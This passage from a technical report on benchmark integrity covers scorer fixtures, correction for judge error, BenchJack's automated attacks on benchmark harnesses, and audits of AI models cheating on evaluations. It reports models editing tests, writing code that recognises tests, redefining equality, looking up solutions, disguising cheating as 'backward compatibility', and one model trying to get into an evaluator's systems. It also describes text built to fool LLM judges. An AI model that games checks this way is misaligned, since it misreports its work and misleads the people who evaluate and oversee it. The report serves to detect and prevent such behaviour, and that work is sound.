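| Vendors may challenge a configuration within a set time | Companies with staff to check results quickly | Small projects may miss the deadline |

Letting vendors configure their own systems avoids the mistakes that Zep alleged, but it requires a limit on resources. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) describes how the memory system MemPalace reached 100% on LoCoMo by retrieving 50 items per question, which in effect returned the entire conversation. With ten items, it found the right material for 60.3% of questions, or 88.9% when a language model re-sorted the results. Benchmark rules for memory software should therefore cap the text retrieved, the number of searches, the time and the cost per question, and fix the answering model. To prevent adaptive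 overfitting, vendors should tune on the public split and freeze their settings before the holdout run.

Even a party with no product to promote makes choices that affect products differently. The AI company Writer tested whether memory software makes models more likely to agree with users' mistaken views, and configured all the systems itself. Zep's *Sycophancy is a design choice* objects that Writer's prompt told the model to answer "solely" from retrieved memories. Zep has an obvious interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable, because an identical instruction can still suit one product's way of storing information better than another's. A standard set-up owned by a competitor is harder to defend. Letta compares models fairly by running them all with its own framework and tools, but that arrangement would not be neutral in a comparison of memory products.

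Vendors often object that neutral defaults understate their products, and the scaffold results show that they can be right. The general-purpose scaffold halved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, and few customers would choose that scaffold for programming. Grok 4's result is harder to interpret because xAI's scaffold may bring out ability that SWE-agent does not, or xAI may have tuned the scaffold to the public tasks. Running both scaffolds on secret tasks would help distinguish these explanations, since an advantage from tuning to particular public tasks should shrink there.

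The objection is weaker when "default" means the settings the vendor itself ships and documents. A customer who follows the instructions gets the measured performance, and a vendor that thinks it is too low can improve its defaults for everyone. But large customers tune their systems, so a default score alone would mislead them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a single fixed scaffold as one valid way to compare models, but warn that any scaffold suits some models better than others. As an alternative, they propose running every model with several scaffolds and reporting how the ranking changes.

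Reporting two configurations is a version of that idea that takes less work. Suppose product A scores 62% with its documented defaults and 80% after its vendor tunes it, while product B scores 72% and 76%. A small firm with no specialists should probably buy B, and a firm with engineers available to tune the product may do better with A. The tuned settings should be public and available to ordinary customers, so that the second score reflects a product they can buy.

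A challenge period can catch mistakes that remain under any of these arrangements. The organiser could send each vendor the configuration used for its product and the product's outputs on public items, and allow 14 days for a reply. A challenge would have to name a setting and cite documentation that existed before the test. The organiser would then change only that setting, rerun the public items, and repeat the holdout run only if the documentation supports the change. Without that condition, vendors could use challenges to collect extra holdout scores. Rivals should be able to challenge too, because a vendor has no reason to report a setting that inflates its own product's score. Mem0's public challenge to Zep's 84% score was self-interested, but Zep then corrected it.

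## Testing the scorer with submissions that should fail

Once every product is properly configured, the organiser must also check that the scorer rewards only work that deserves it. Before release, the organiser can submit work that should fail, as a dishonest vendor might, along with correct work that should pass. Because the organiser knows the correct mark for each of these fixtures in advance, they can expose a fault that a blind re-implementation can miss, such as a lenient judge that both versions share.

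### Five submissions and their pass criteria

| Submission | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Nothing: an empty answer, or an agent that stops at once | Zero on every item |
| The same answer to every item | No better than guessing on multiple-choice items, and zero elsewhere unless the answer happens to be right |
| Fluent wrong answers, some specific and some vague | The scorer accepts fewer than 1 in 30 of each kind |
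| Work that tries to alter the test conditions | The same score as without the attempt, and a record of it in the log |
| Reference solutions, and correct answers in other wordings | Every reference solution passes in every run, and fewer than 1 in 70 reworded answers fail |

The empty submission is the easiest test to run, and it has exposed serious faults. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried it on τ-bench's airline tasks, which test customer-service agents. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35%. The tasks that the do-nothing agent passed are deliberately impossible, and the scorer checks only that nothing has changed. AutoMem, a maker of memory software, found a similar fault in its own scorer for LoCoMo, the memory benchmark that Mem0 and Zep argued over.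 The code compared answers in the fifth category with a blank key and marked them all correct.

A submission that gives the same answer to every question should score no better than chance. If B is the right option for 120 of 400 four-option questions, always answering B scores 30% instead of 25%. The organiser can fix this by reordering the options so that each letter is correct equally often.

When a language model is the judge, this test needs to include text designed to confuse it. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with a reference model's, plain appeals for a good mark won less than 1% of comparisons. Text designed to confuse the judge won 86.5% after the benchmark's adjustment for length, while the best verified real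 model had 57.5%. The same approach scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, ahead of the best model's 8.96, and 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto, about level with the leader.

Zheng and colleagues developed the attack text on other public questions, treating the benchmarks' own questions as secret. A holdout would therefore not have stopped the attack, and the null model would have scored about as well on held-out questions as on public ones. The judge was a GPT-4 version from 2023, and newer judges may resist this text. An organiser should still include deliberately misleading answers among the fixtures and repeat the test whenever the judge changes.

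The organiser can use a harmless fixture, rather than a working attack, to test whether a system can alter the test conditions. The fixture tries to leave a marker in every file and folder that affects scoring, and to read a dummy answer key containing an invented word. The scorer passes if no marker reaches the scoring stage and the invented word never appears in the output.

Reference solutions should all pass, and the organiser should run them many times because some tests fail at random. Five runs have a 41% chance of exposing a test that fails one time in ten, while 20 runs have an 88% chance. Regular reruns also catch tasks that break after release. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

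Submitting correct answers in different wordings tests whether a scorer is too strict. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". In a more serious case, AutoMem's scorer failed to match dates that were present in the answers. After the repair, AutoMem's score on questions about time rose from 22.2% to 92.06%.

### The LoCoMo audit

Scoring the reference answers can't reveal errors in the answer key, because the scorer compares each answer with itself. LoCoMo's reference answers would have passed this test, but Penfield Labs checked them against the conversations and found that 99 of the 1,540 were wrong.

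One answer key gives "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. The model name comes from a search term used to find the picture, and memory software never receives it. Another answer key gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday". For 24 questions, the answer key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

A system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6% if marked strictly against these keys. Zep advertises 94.7%, which is higher. If that score covers the same 1,540 questions and the audit is right, at least 17 of the answers marked correct were credited because they matched a wrong key or because the judging was lenient.

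Penfield Labs also tested the judge, GPT-4o mini, with the settings and prompts from published evaluations. For each question, Penfield Labs generated a wrong answer that stayed on topic but missed every specific detail. The judge accepted 62.81% of these vague answers, but rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. Memory software tends to produce vague answers when it finds the right conversation but retrieves nothing useful from it, so the judge often accepts a type of failure that the benchmark should detect.

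### How judging errors change a score

Let t be the share of answers that are really correct, m the share of correct answers that the scorer rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

observed score = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Suppose a system answers half the questions correctly and the judge never rejects a right answer. If all its wrong answers are vague, f is about 0.63 and the observed score is about 81%. If they are all specific, f is about 0.11 and the score is about 56%. Two equally accurate systems can therefore score 25 points apart because they make different kinds of mistakes. A system that is right 60% of the time but makes only specific errors scores about 64%, which is lower than the less accurate system that makes only vague ones.

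Real systems make both kinds of mistakes, so their value of f should lie between these extremes. Penfield Labs goes too far in concluding that score differences smaller than 63% can't be interpreted. If two systems have the same f and m, their observed scores differ by (1 − m − f) times the true difference. With f at 0.63 and m at zero, a true lead of 20 points shrinks to 7.4, but the order is still correct. Rankings become unreliable when the error rates differ between systems, or when the reduced lead is small enough for chance to reverse it.

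The limits of 1 in 30 and 1 in 70 for the fixtures come from the same formula. For a system that is right 70% of the time, accepting a fraction f of wrong answers adds 0.3f to the score, and rejecting a fraction m of right ones subtracts 0.7m. To keep each effect below 1 point, f must be under 3.3% and m under 1.4%. If the scorer makes no mistakes, testing it on about 90 wrong answers and 210 reworded right ones is enough to show with 95% confidence that it meets both limits. If it accepts one wrong answer, the organiser needs about 140 wrong answers instead of 90. Each kind of wrong answer needs its own count, since a good result on specific errors could hide a bad one on vague answers.

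If a benchmark has to use an imperfect judge, the organiser can turn the formula round to estimate the true score:

t = (observed score − f) / (1 − m − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. People mark a sample of answers, and the organiser compares their marks with the judge's to estimate m and f. The standard error of the corrected score is approximately

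√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + t² m(1 − m)/n₁ ) / (1 − m − f)

where p is the observed score on n items, and the sample contains n₀ wrong answers and n₁ right ones.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 1,540 answers. In a human-marked sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, it rejects 10 of the right ones and accepts 30 of the wrong ones. The corrected score is (0.80 − 0.30)/0.60, or 83%, with a standard error of 4.7 points. The raw score has a standard error of only 1.0 point, but it includes the judge's errors. Marking ten times as many answers by hand would reduce the corrected score's standard error to 2.2 points.

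The organiser should measure m and f separately for each system, even though estimating them once and applying them to every system would take less work. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the judge Mistral Large on biology questions from the exam MMLU-Pro and found that 1 − m − f was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using shared error rates in this subject produced a confident estimate that put the weaker model ahead. A judge with a value as low as 0.09 needs replacing, because the correction would multiply every sampling error by about eleven.

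### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Scoring an agent is harder than scoring a written answer because the agent can act on the computer where the test runs. Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025 to help organisers find the resulting faults. The checklist covers task validity (a system can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested) and outcome validity (the scorer passes a task only if the system completed it). It also covers what organisers should report, including known flaws, statistical uncertainty and simple baselines such as an agent that does nothing.

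Of the ten popular benchmarks assessed, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could have scored 100% without doing any of the work by changing the tests. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because its test inputs varied too little. Repairs based on the checklist reduced overestimation on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 33 points.

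### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

A checklist's results depend on who fills it in. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for flaws with BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. BenchJack maps how the benchmark calculates scores, looks for eight classes of flaw, then builds an attack and runs it through the official harness. The attack may use only information and actions available to a system under test.

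The table gives the eight classes and the number of benchmarks in which each contributed to the main attack. Some attacks used two classes.

| Class of flaw | Benchmarks, of ten | Fixture most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The system and the scorer share an environment | 4 | Altered test conditions |
| The system can reach the reference answers | 2 | Dummy answer key |
| The scorer runs code supplied by the system | 2 | Altered test conditions |
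| The judge treats an answer as instructions | 0 | Misleading constant answer |
| Text matching is too loose | 1 | Constant and wrong answers |
| The scoring logic has gaps | 1 | Empty submission |
| The scorer relies on results that the system can change | 4 | Altered test conditions |
| The system has permissions it doesn't need | 0 | Altered test conditions |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws. Its attacks achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks, and scored below 90% only on AgentBench. The working attacks are stronger evidence than the number of flaws, because an attack confirms only the flaws it uses, and many of the 219 affect only one task.

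These results don't show that published scores on these benchmarks are fraudulent. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, Zhu and colleagues estimated that agents that weren't trying to attack the scorer got scores 1.4 to 5.2% too high, while BenchJack's deliberate attack got nearly full marks. The four benchmarks that appear in both studies were still open to attack ten months after the checklist drew attention to their faults.

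Wang and colleagues then paired BenchJack with a second coding agent that repaired the flaws. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks. But when BenchJack searched for new attacks, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had fairly good isolation and strict formats for results. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were still vulnerable, including none on WebArena and OSWorld.

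The other six include SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where small repairs did not fix the main weakness. If a system and its scorer run in the same environment, the organiser has to redesign the harness to separate them.

Even a result of zero shows only that this attacker found no working exploit. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an earlier attack by the team reached 73% on OSWorld in April 2026. BenchJack passed 90% a month later, so some tasks that had seemed safe probably weren't. The experiment also used Claude Code for both attack and repair, so the two agents may have missed the same flaws. Organisers should add a human attacker and a tool built on another company's model. They should also rerun the reference solutions after every repair, because a stricter scorer may reject correct work.

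### Models that cheat without being asked

A scorer's weaknesses matter even if every vendor is honest, because a model can find them during a test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its old test records for examples. Hamin and Edelman reported the findings in November 2025 and divided them into two categories. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

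| Benchmark | Category | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked had tried to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench puzzle, and every guess failed. CAISI defines cheating without regard to whether the model meant to break a rule. It explains in its *Background* that an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way and puts models that keep to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage.

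The security company Dreadnode found far more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles. The models could search the web, where solutions to old puzzles are easy to find. Each model tried every puzzle under three conditions: no instruction about cheating, a standard instruction to solve it legitimately, and a severe warning that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

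| | No instruction | Standard instruction | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 11 of 185 (5.9%) |
| All passes, as a share of runs | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Passes without cheating, as a share of runs | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

With no instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved nothing in that condition.

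Removing cheated passes from a score gives a lower bound on ability, so 26.1% should not be read as the models' true ability. With the standard instruction not to cheat, the models passed about as many puzzles as they did without it, but more of the passes were clean. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles with no instruction, eight of them cleanly, and solved 20 cleanly when told not to cheat. The models often seem to have looked up solutions that they could have worked out.

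Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that the instructions did not measurably reduce performance. That is plausible for the standard instruction but less clear for the severe warning, under which Opus 4.8 solved only 14 puzzles, a drop of six. Each model tried each puzzle once per condition, and the paper estimates that chance alone can change a model's total by about four. The drop is larger than that, but it is also one of the biggest changes among 22 models, so it could still be due to chance. The same uncertainty applies to the claim in Kouremetis's online summary that the instructions made four models cheat more. The full paper treats such increases as noise.

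The instructions mainly reduced web searches for solutions, which fell from 161 runs in the first condition to 25 in the last. Attempts to find answers in the test environment did not fall; there were 15 such runs at first and 20 under the severe warning. Eight models still had at least one cheated pass under that warning, so an instruction can't replace proper isolation.

### Why the audits report such different rates

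CAISI's 0.3% and Dreadnode's 37.1% both come from Cybench but measure different things. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite an audit called Meerkat, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on the institute's own hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the institute's rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%.

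| Audit | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Success because of cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat, Cybench | Success because of cheating | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| UK institute, GPT-5.4 | Any attempt | All runs | 14.1% |
| Dreadnode, GPT-5.4, no instruction | Any attempt | All runs | 56.5% |
| Dreadnode, all models, no instruction | Success with any sign of cheating | Successful runs | 37.1% |

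Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all its runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate. Part of the remaining difference comes from how each defined cheating. Dreadnode counted a web search that named the puzzle or its contest, even if the model found nothing useful, while CAISI counted only successes that resulted from cheating.

Dreadnode also tested newer models than CAISI did and gave them dedicated search tools, whereas CAISI's models had to reach the web through code. CAISI's four successful cases on Cybench came from GPT-5 and o3, and its average included older models that were worse at using tools.

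Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may already have suppressed some cheating. That could apply to the UK institute, whose tasks have explicit rules, but it doesn't explain CAISI's low rate. CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench prompts had not told models to avoid looking up solutions.

Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes. Applying both definitions to the same transcripts would isolate the effect of the definition. Until someone does that, a rate from one audit is weak evidence of how much cheating to expect on another benchmark.

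### Isolation, blocked answers and transcript review

The most important fix is to keep the scorer out of the system's reach. When a run ends, the harness should stop the system, copy only the requested output into a fresh environment, and score it there with code and answers the system has never been able to access. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark built this way, following the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One agent tries to improve a scientific model without access to the held-out data, a second scores the result with the standard evaluator, and a third checks the record for gaming.

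Isolation also has to cover the organiser's other computers. The UK institute once gave a model a task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the institute has since strengthened its defences.

The next step is to remove every way an agent could get the answers. CAISI now runs programming tests offline. Its cybersecurity tests allow software installation and access to a short list of approved websites, because hackers legitimately consult manuals and reference tables. Answers can also be inside the test environment, in configuration files or a project's later history. CAISI found a Cybench solution in a configuration file that its agents could read.

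Clear rules also help, provided they forbid only what the organiser intends. CAISI had told models on CVE-Bench not to look up further information about a vulnerability, although it considered reading the target's source code reasonable. A model that obeyed the rule was at a disadvantage. The new version allows models to read the code but not to look up analyses of the vulnerability.

Reviewing transcripts, the full records of what a system did, can catch ways of cheating that the organiser overlooked. Asking the model isn't enough, because in the UK institute's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Dreadnode first used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a reviewer, but it missed signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages. The team then added a search for suspicious text patterns, asked the reviewer to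 reconsider disagreements, and sent unresolved cases to a person. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models being tested, and had the second-lowest cheating rate. The extra checks limit any bias in its own favour, but a reviewer that wasn't being tested would have been better.

CAISI got better results by giving its reviewer models the intended solution, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and by combining the verdicts of several models. If the transcripts contain holdout items, the reviewers should be open-weight models running on the organiser's own machines, because using a closed model would send the items to its vendor.

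Reviewers also need to be tested with fixtures, so an organiser can add 50 transcripts with known cheating and 50 clean ones to those under review. If the reviewer finds 40 of the 50 cheats, it misses about one in five, and a measured cheating rate of 8% suggests a true rate of about 10%. This estimate assumes that the reviewer flags no clean runs and that real cheating is as easy to spot as the planted cases.

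When a review confirms that a system cheated on an item, the organiser should close the loophole it used and rerun the item. Counting the item as failed would understate what the system can do, as it would have for Opus 4.8. The organiser should publish the original pass rate, the number of passes obtained by cheating and the score after the rerun.

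## Test items that expose memorised answers and shortcuts

Even a correct scorer will give full marks to a system that memorised an answer or took a shortcut. Organisers can catch some of these systems with fixtures that produce the expected result only when the system does the task as intended. They can alter known items, set tasks that are impossible to pass without cheating, randomise the answer key, or repeat inputs to reveal stored results.

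### Altered copies of known items

Suppose a public question asks for the price of 12 pens at $3 each, and an altered copy asks about 14 pens. A system that works out the price answers $42, while one that has memorised the original answer may still give $36.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents contrast sets for ten language datasets. A contrast set is a group of items that differ only slightly from an original, usually enough to change the right answer. In one dataset, a model judges whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. The researchers changed the number of dogs in a sentence from two to three, or replaced a photograph. For most datasets, each change took one to three minutes, so 1,000 altered items would take 17 to 50 hours.

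Leading models of the time scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the altered items. The largest decline was on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, where the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. The model answered every version correctly in only 39% of the sets.

The researchers also took parts of four tests themselves. On three of the tests, they scored at most 3 points lower on the altered items than on the originals, so the alterations did not make the items much harder for people. On the fourth, Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder questions may explain nearly half of the model's drop. Altered items can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out, even when a model scores well, because nobody can write every possible variation.

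The wrong answers are often more informative than the size of the drop in score. Suppose a system fails 30 of 200 altered four-option questions, and in 24 of those failures it picks the option that was right in the original. Random errors would match that option about ten times, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The system is probably either remembering the originals or overlooking the changes. To find out which, the organiser can alter some secret items too. The system can't have memorised those originals, so a similar pattern there would suggest that it overlooks the changes.

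### GSM-Symbolic's 50 versions of 100 questions

A program can produce altered copies in bulk. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K into templates, with variables for the names and numbers and rules to keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions. They also made a version called NoOp, which adds a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

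The table shows four of the 25 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier. The last column shows the drop from the original to the altered questions, divided by the standard deviation across the 50 sets.

| Model | Original 100 questions | Altered questions, average | NoOp questions | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% | 3.3 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% | 2.6 |
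| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% | 0.1 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues report that the drops are statistically significant for most models, but they treat the score on the 100 originals as exact. They acknowledge that the drops would not be significant under a two-sample test, which other researchers had recommended. As a compromise, the last column shows how unusual the original set would be if it were just another set from the same templates. By that measure, some models dropped by more than chance would explain.

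For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was on the high side of the distribution. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it may seem, because every model took the same 100 originals. If those were slightly easier than the altered versions, nearly all the models would score lower on the altered versions even without memorisation. The altered questions do have somewhat more three-digit answers, which could make them harder. The organiser needs clean reference systems to measure the difference in difficulty, as with a gap between public and held-out scores.

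The NoOp drops are far too large to be chance, but they mainly measure how easily irrelevant details distract a model, and a model that had never seen GSM8K could make the same mistakes. In one question, Oliver picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis, and five of them are smaller than average. Two models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185 instead of 190.

### Tasks that no honest system can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so that, unlike with an altered question, no correct answer can pass. If the instructions imply that a function should return 4, the "one-off" version might have a single test that wrongly expects 5, while the tests in the "conflicting" version require both 4 and 5. The agent is told to follow the instructions and report faulty tests, so any pass is a violation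 and the ideal score is zero.

For each version, the team made 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and 349 from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software. For SWE-bench, they discarded any changed test that passed with either the original repair or no repair. This check would miss a changed test file that doesn't run, since it would fail in both cases.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected output, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

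Small changes to the set-up had large effects on how often models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1% under the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, its rate was still 54% under strict instructions, but fell to 9% when the agent could stop and ask for a human. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also reduced scores on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss, but agents could still write code that recognised the tests.

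Impossible tasks also produce known cases of cheating, which can be used to test a transcript reviewer. Reviewer models caught 86–89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench ones. Some agents escaped detection by describing the forbidden behaviour as "backward compatibility".

### Results on models from 2026

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer Claude models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, keeping the original instructions against cheating. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated on 28–30% of the tasks, and Fable 5 on 18%. With 348 tasks, a difference of 11 points is more than three standard errors, so Fable 5 probably cheats less than the other four.

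The same models then did ten sessions of legitimate maintenance, in which the code was right and a test was out of date, and kept notes. With its notes loaded, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of the impossible tasks, up from 29%. Fable 5's rate barely changed. An organiser who tests only agents with empty memories could therefore underestimate cheating by agents that customers have used for months.

For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. Seven models tried every task under six conditions, such as a threat of shutdown or a warning that a human would review all changes.

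| Model | Attempts with cheating, of 120 | Cheating attempts whose report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 |

These rates partly reflect an ambiguity in the task. The agent had to follow the specification but was also told that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. A programmer might reasonably satisfy the faulty test and tell the client about it, as Kimi K3 usually did. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained the conflict, which is harder to excuse.

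When the researchers added guidance that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Each model made only 40 attempts, so the result is consistent with a true cheating rate of up to about 7% for any one model. Clear wording may also be less effective on larger tasks, since the Claude models tested by Liang and colleagues cheated despite strict instructions.

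A model's behaviour on impossible tasks may not predict what it does when it can succeed honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) therefore tests whether agents take shortcuts on tasks they could complete properly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as near-duplicates of test records in the training data. Judges classified 57.1% of the submitted solutions as exploiting a shortcut, and a prompt that stressed valid methods reduced this share by only 6.2 points. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses traps planted in 89 programming environments to record violations automatically, whereas *BAITBENCH* relies on judges' opinions.

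*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found violations in 71 of 104 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to pass on SWE-bench Pro, an ordinary benchmark, and none in 96 for GPT-6 Astra. Because one model's results may not hold for its successor, organisers should repeat these tests for every release.

### An answer key with a known ceiling

In 2025, Takashi Ishida and colleagues proposed a different trap, in which the organiser writes questions with several equally valid answers and draws one at random as the official answer. For example, a question might ask for a prime number between 20 and 30. Both 23 and 29 are correct, but the published key contains only 29.

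Suppose a benchmark has 400 such items, each with two valid answers. A system that can solve every item but doesn't know the key matches it half the time, so its expected score is 50%. The standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

A score of 60% is four standard errors above the highest expected score for a system that hasn't seen the answer key. Such a system would score this high less than once in 20,000 attempts, so the result suggests that the tested system had seen the key.

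The calculation holds even if a system always prefers the smaller number, because the randomness comes from the organiser's draw. It also holds if one of the "valid" answers is wrong. But it requires the organiser to draw each answer independently and not to replace items after seeing how systems answer them.

Weaker systems can cheat without crossing the ceiling. If a system can solve a share a of the items and knows the key for a share k, its expected score is

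k + (1 − k) × a/2

A system that solves every item and knows a fifth of the answer key scores 60%, above the 50% or so expected if it knew none of the key. A system that solves 40% of the items and knows a fifth of the key scores 36% instead of 20%, but this is still below 50%, so the score doesn't reveal the leak. The test is therefore most useful near the top of a leaderboard.

Randomising the key also makes scores less precise as a measure of ability. For a system that can solve 80% of the items, an organiser would need about six times as many items to measure ability equally well. The organiser can avoid this by marking each output twice, once against all valid answers to measure ability and once against the published key to look for leaks.

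*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar mathematics with deliberately wrong answers. It adds phrases such as "Trust your intuition" to some questions and assigns each phrase a random option as its "correct" answer. A phrase counts as a match if the model's most common answer to questions containing it is the assigned option. With eight phrases and ten options, a model that has not trained on the test has a 0.000073% chance of matching at least seven. After one round of training on the marked test, five open models each matched at least seven, up from at most one.

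That evidence is strong, but the experimental conditions were favourable because the models trained on the test alone, whereas real leaks are diluted in other data. A vendor could also find the odd phrases and delete the questions that contain them. A randomised key has no such phrases and spreads no false answers. It also marks the answers, so it may survive copying that removes a canary string from the file.

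### Repeated inputs in MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by MLCommons, measures how fast computers run AI models. Hardware vendors can game a speed test like this by saving the model's answer to an image and returning it without running the model again, which would make the hardware look faster than it is.

One of the benchmark's compliance tests sends the same input repeatedly and compares the machine's speed with its speed in a normal run. A machine that processes 1,000 images a second when they are all different, but 5,000 a second when they are all the same, is probably reusing an answer. The organiser has to allow a small margin, because ordinary computer memory can also make repeated work slightly faster.

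Another compliance test checks whether a machine uses a quicker, less careful calculation when the benchmark measures speed than when it measures accuracy. It records a sample of answers during a timed run and compares them with those from the accuracy run. A mismatch suggests that the vendor used different calculations for the two runs.

Dell Technologies, which submits results, says compliance testing is a way to ensure that every submitter takes part fairly. MLCommons lets submitters add the compliance runs with a single setting, which makes the tests easy to repeat. But vendors run them on their own machines, and a dishonest one could write software that recognises a compliance run. An auditor who randomly mixes repeated inputs into a normal run would be harder to fool.

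The same idea could expose stored answers in a language model's scaffold. An organiser could time the system on public items and on altered copies of similar length. Much faster replies to the public items would suggest stored answers. Many vendors openly reuse earlier processing to save customers money, so the organiser has to specify in the rules which kinds of storage are allowed.

### Items chosen because models fail them

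Organisers can also search for weaknesses through adversarial collection, which means keeping the items that current models get wrong. For Adversarial NLI (2019), people wrote statements that a model misjudged when asked whether each followed from a passage. Other people checked the answers, and the researchers repeated the process against stronger models for three rounds.

HellaSwag, also from 2019, used software to select its false answers. One model wrote false endings to descriptions of everyday events, and others filtered out the endings that were easy to recognise as false. People chose the true ending over 95% of the time, while the best models then available scored below 50%.

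The selection is unfair to the models used to make it. Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 candidate items, and the organiser keeps only the 200 that A failed. A will score close to zero on them. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, it will solve about 160, or 80%. Even if B shares half of A's failures, it will solve 100, which puts two equally good models about 50 points apart.

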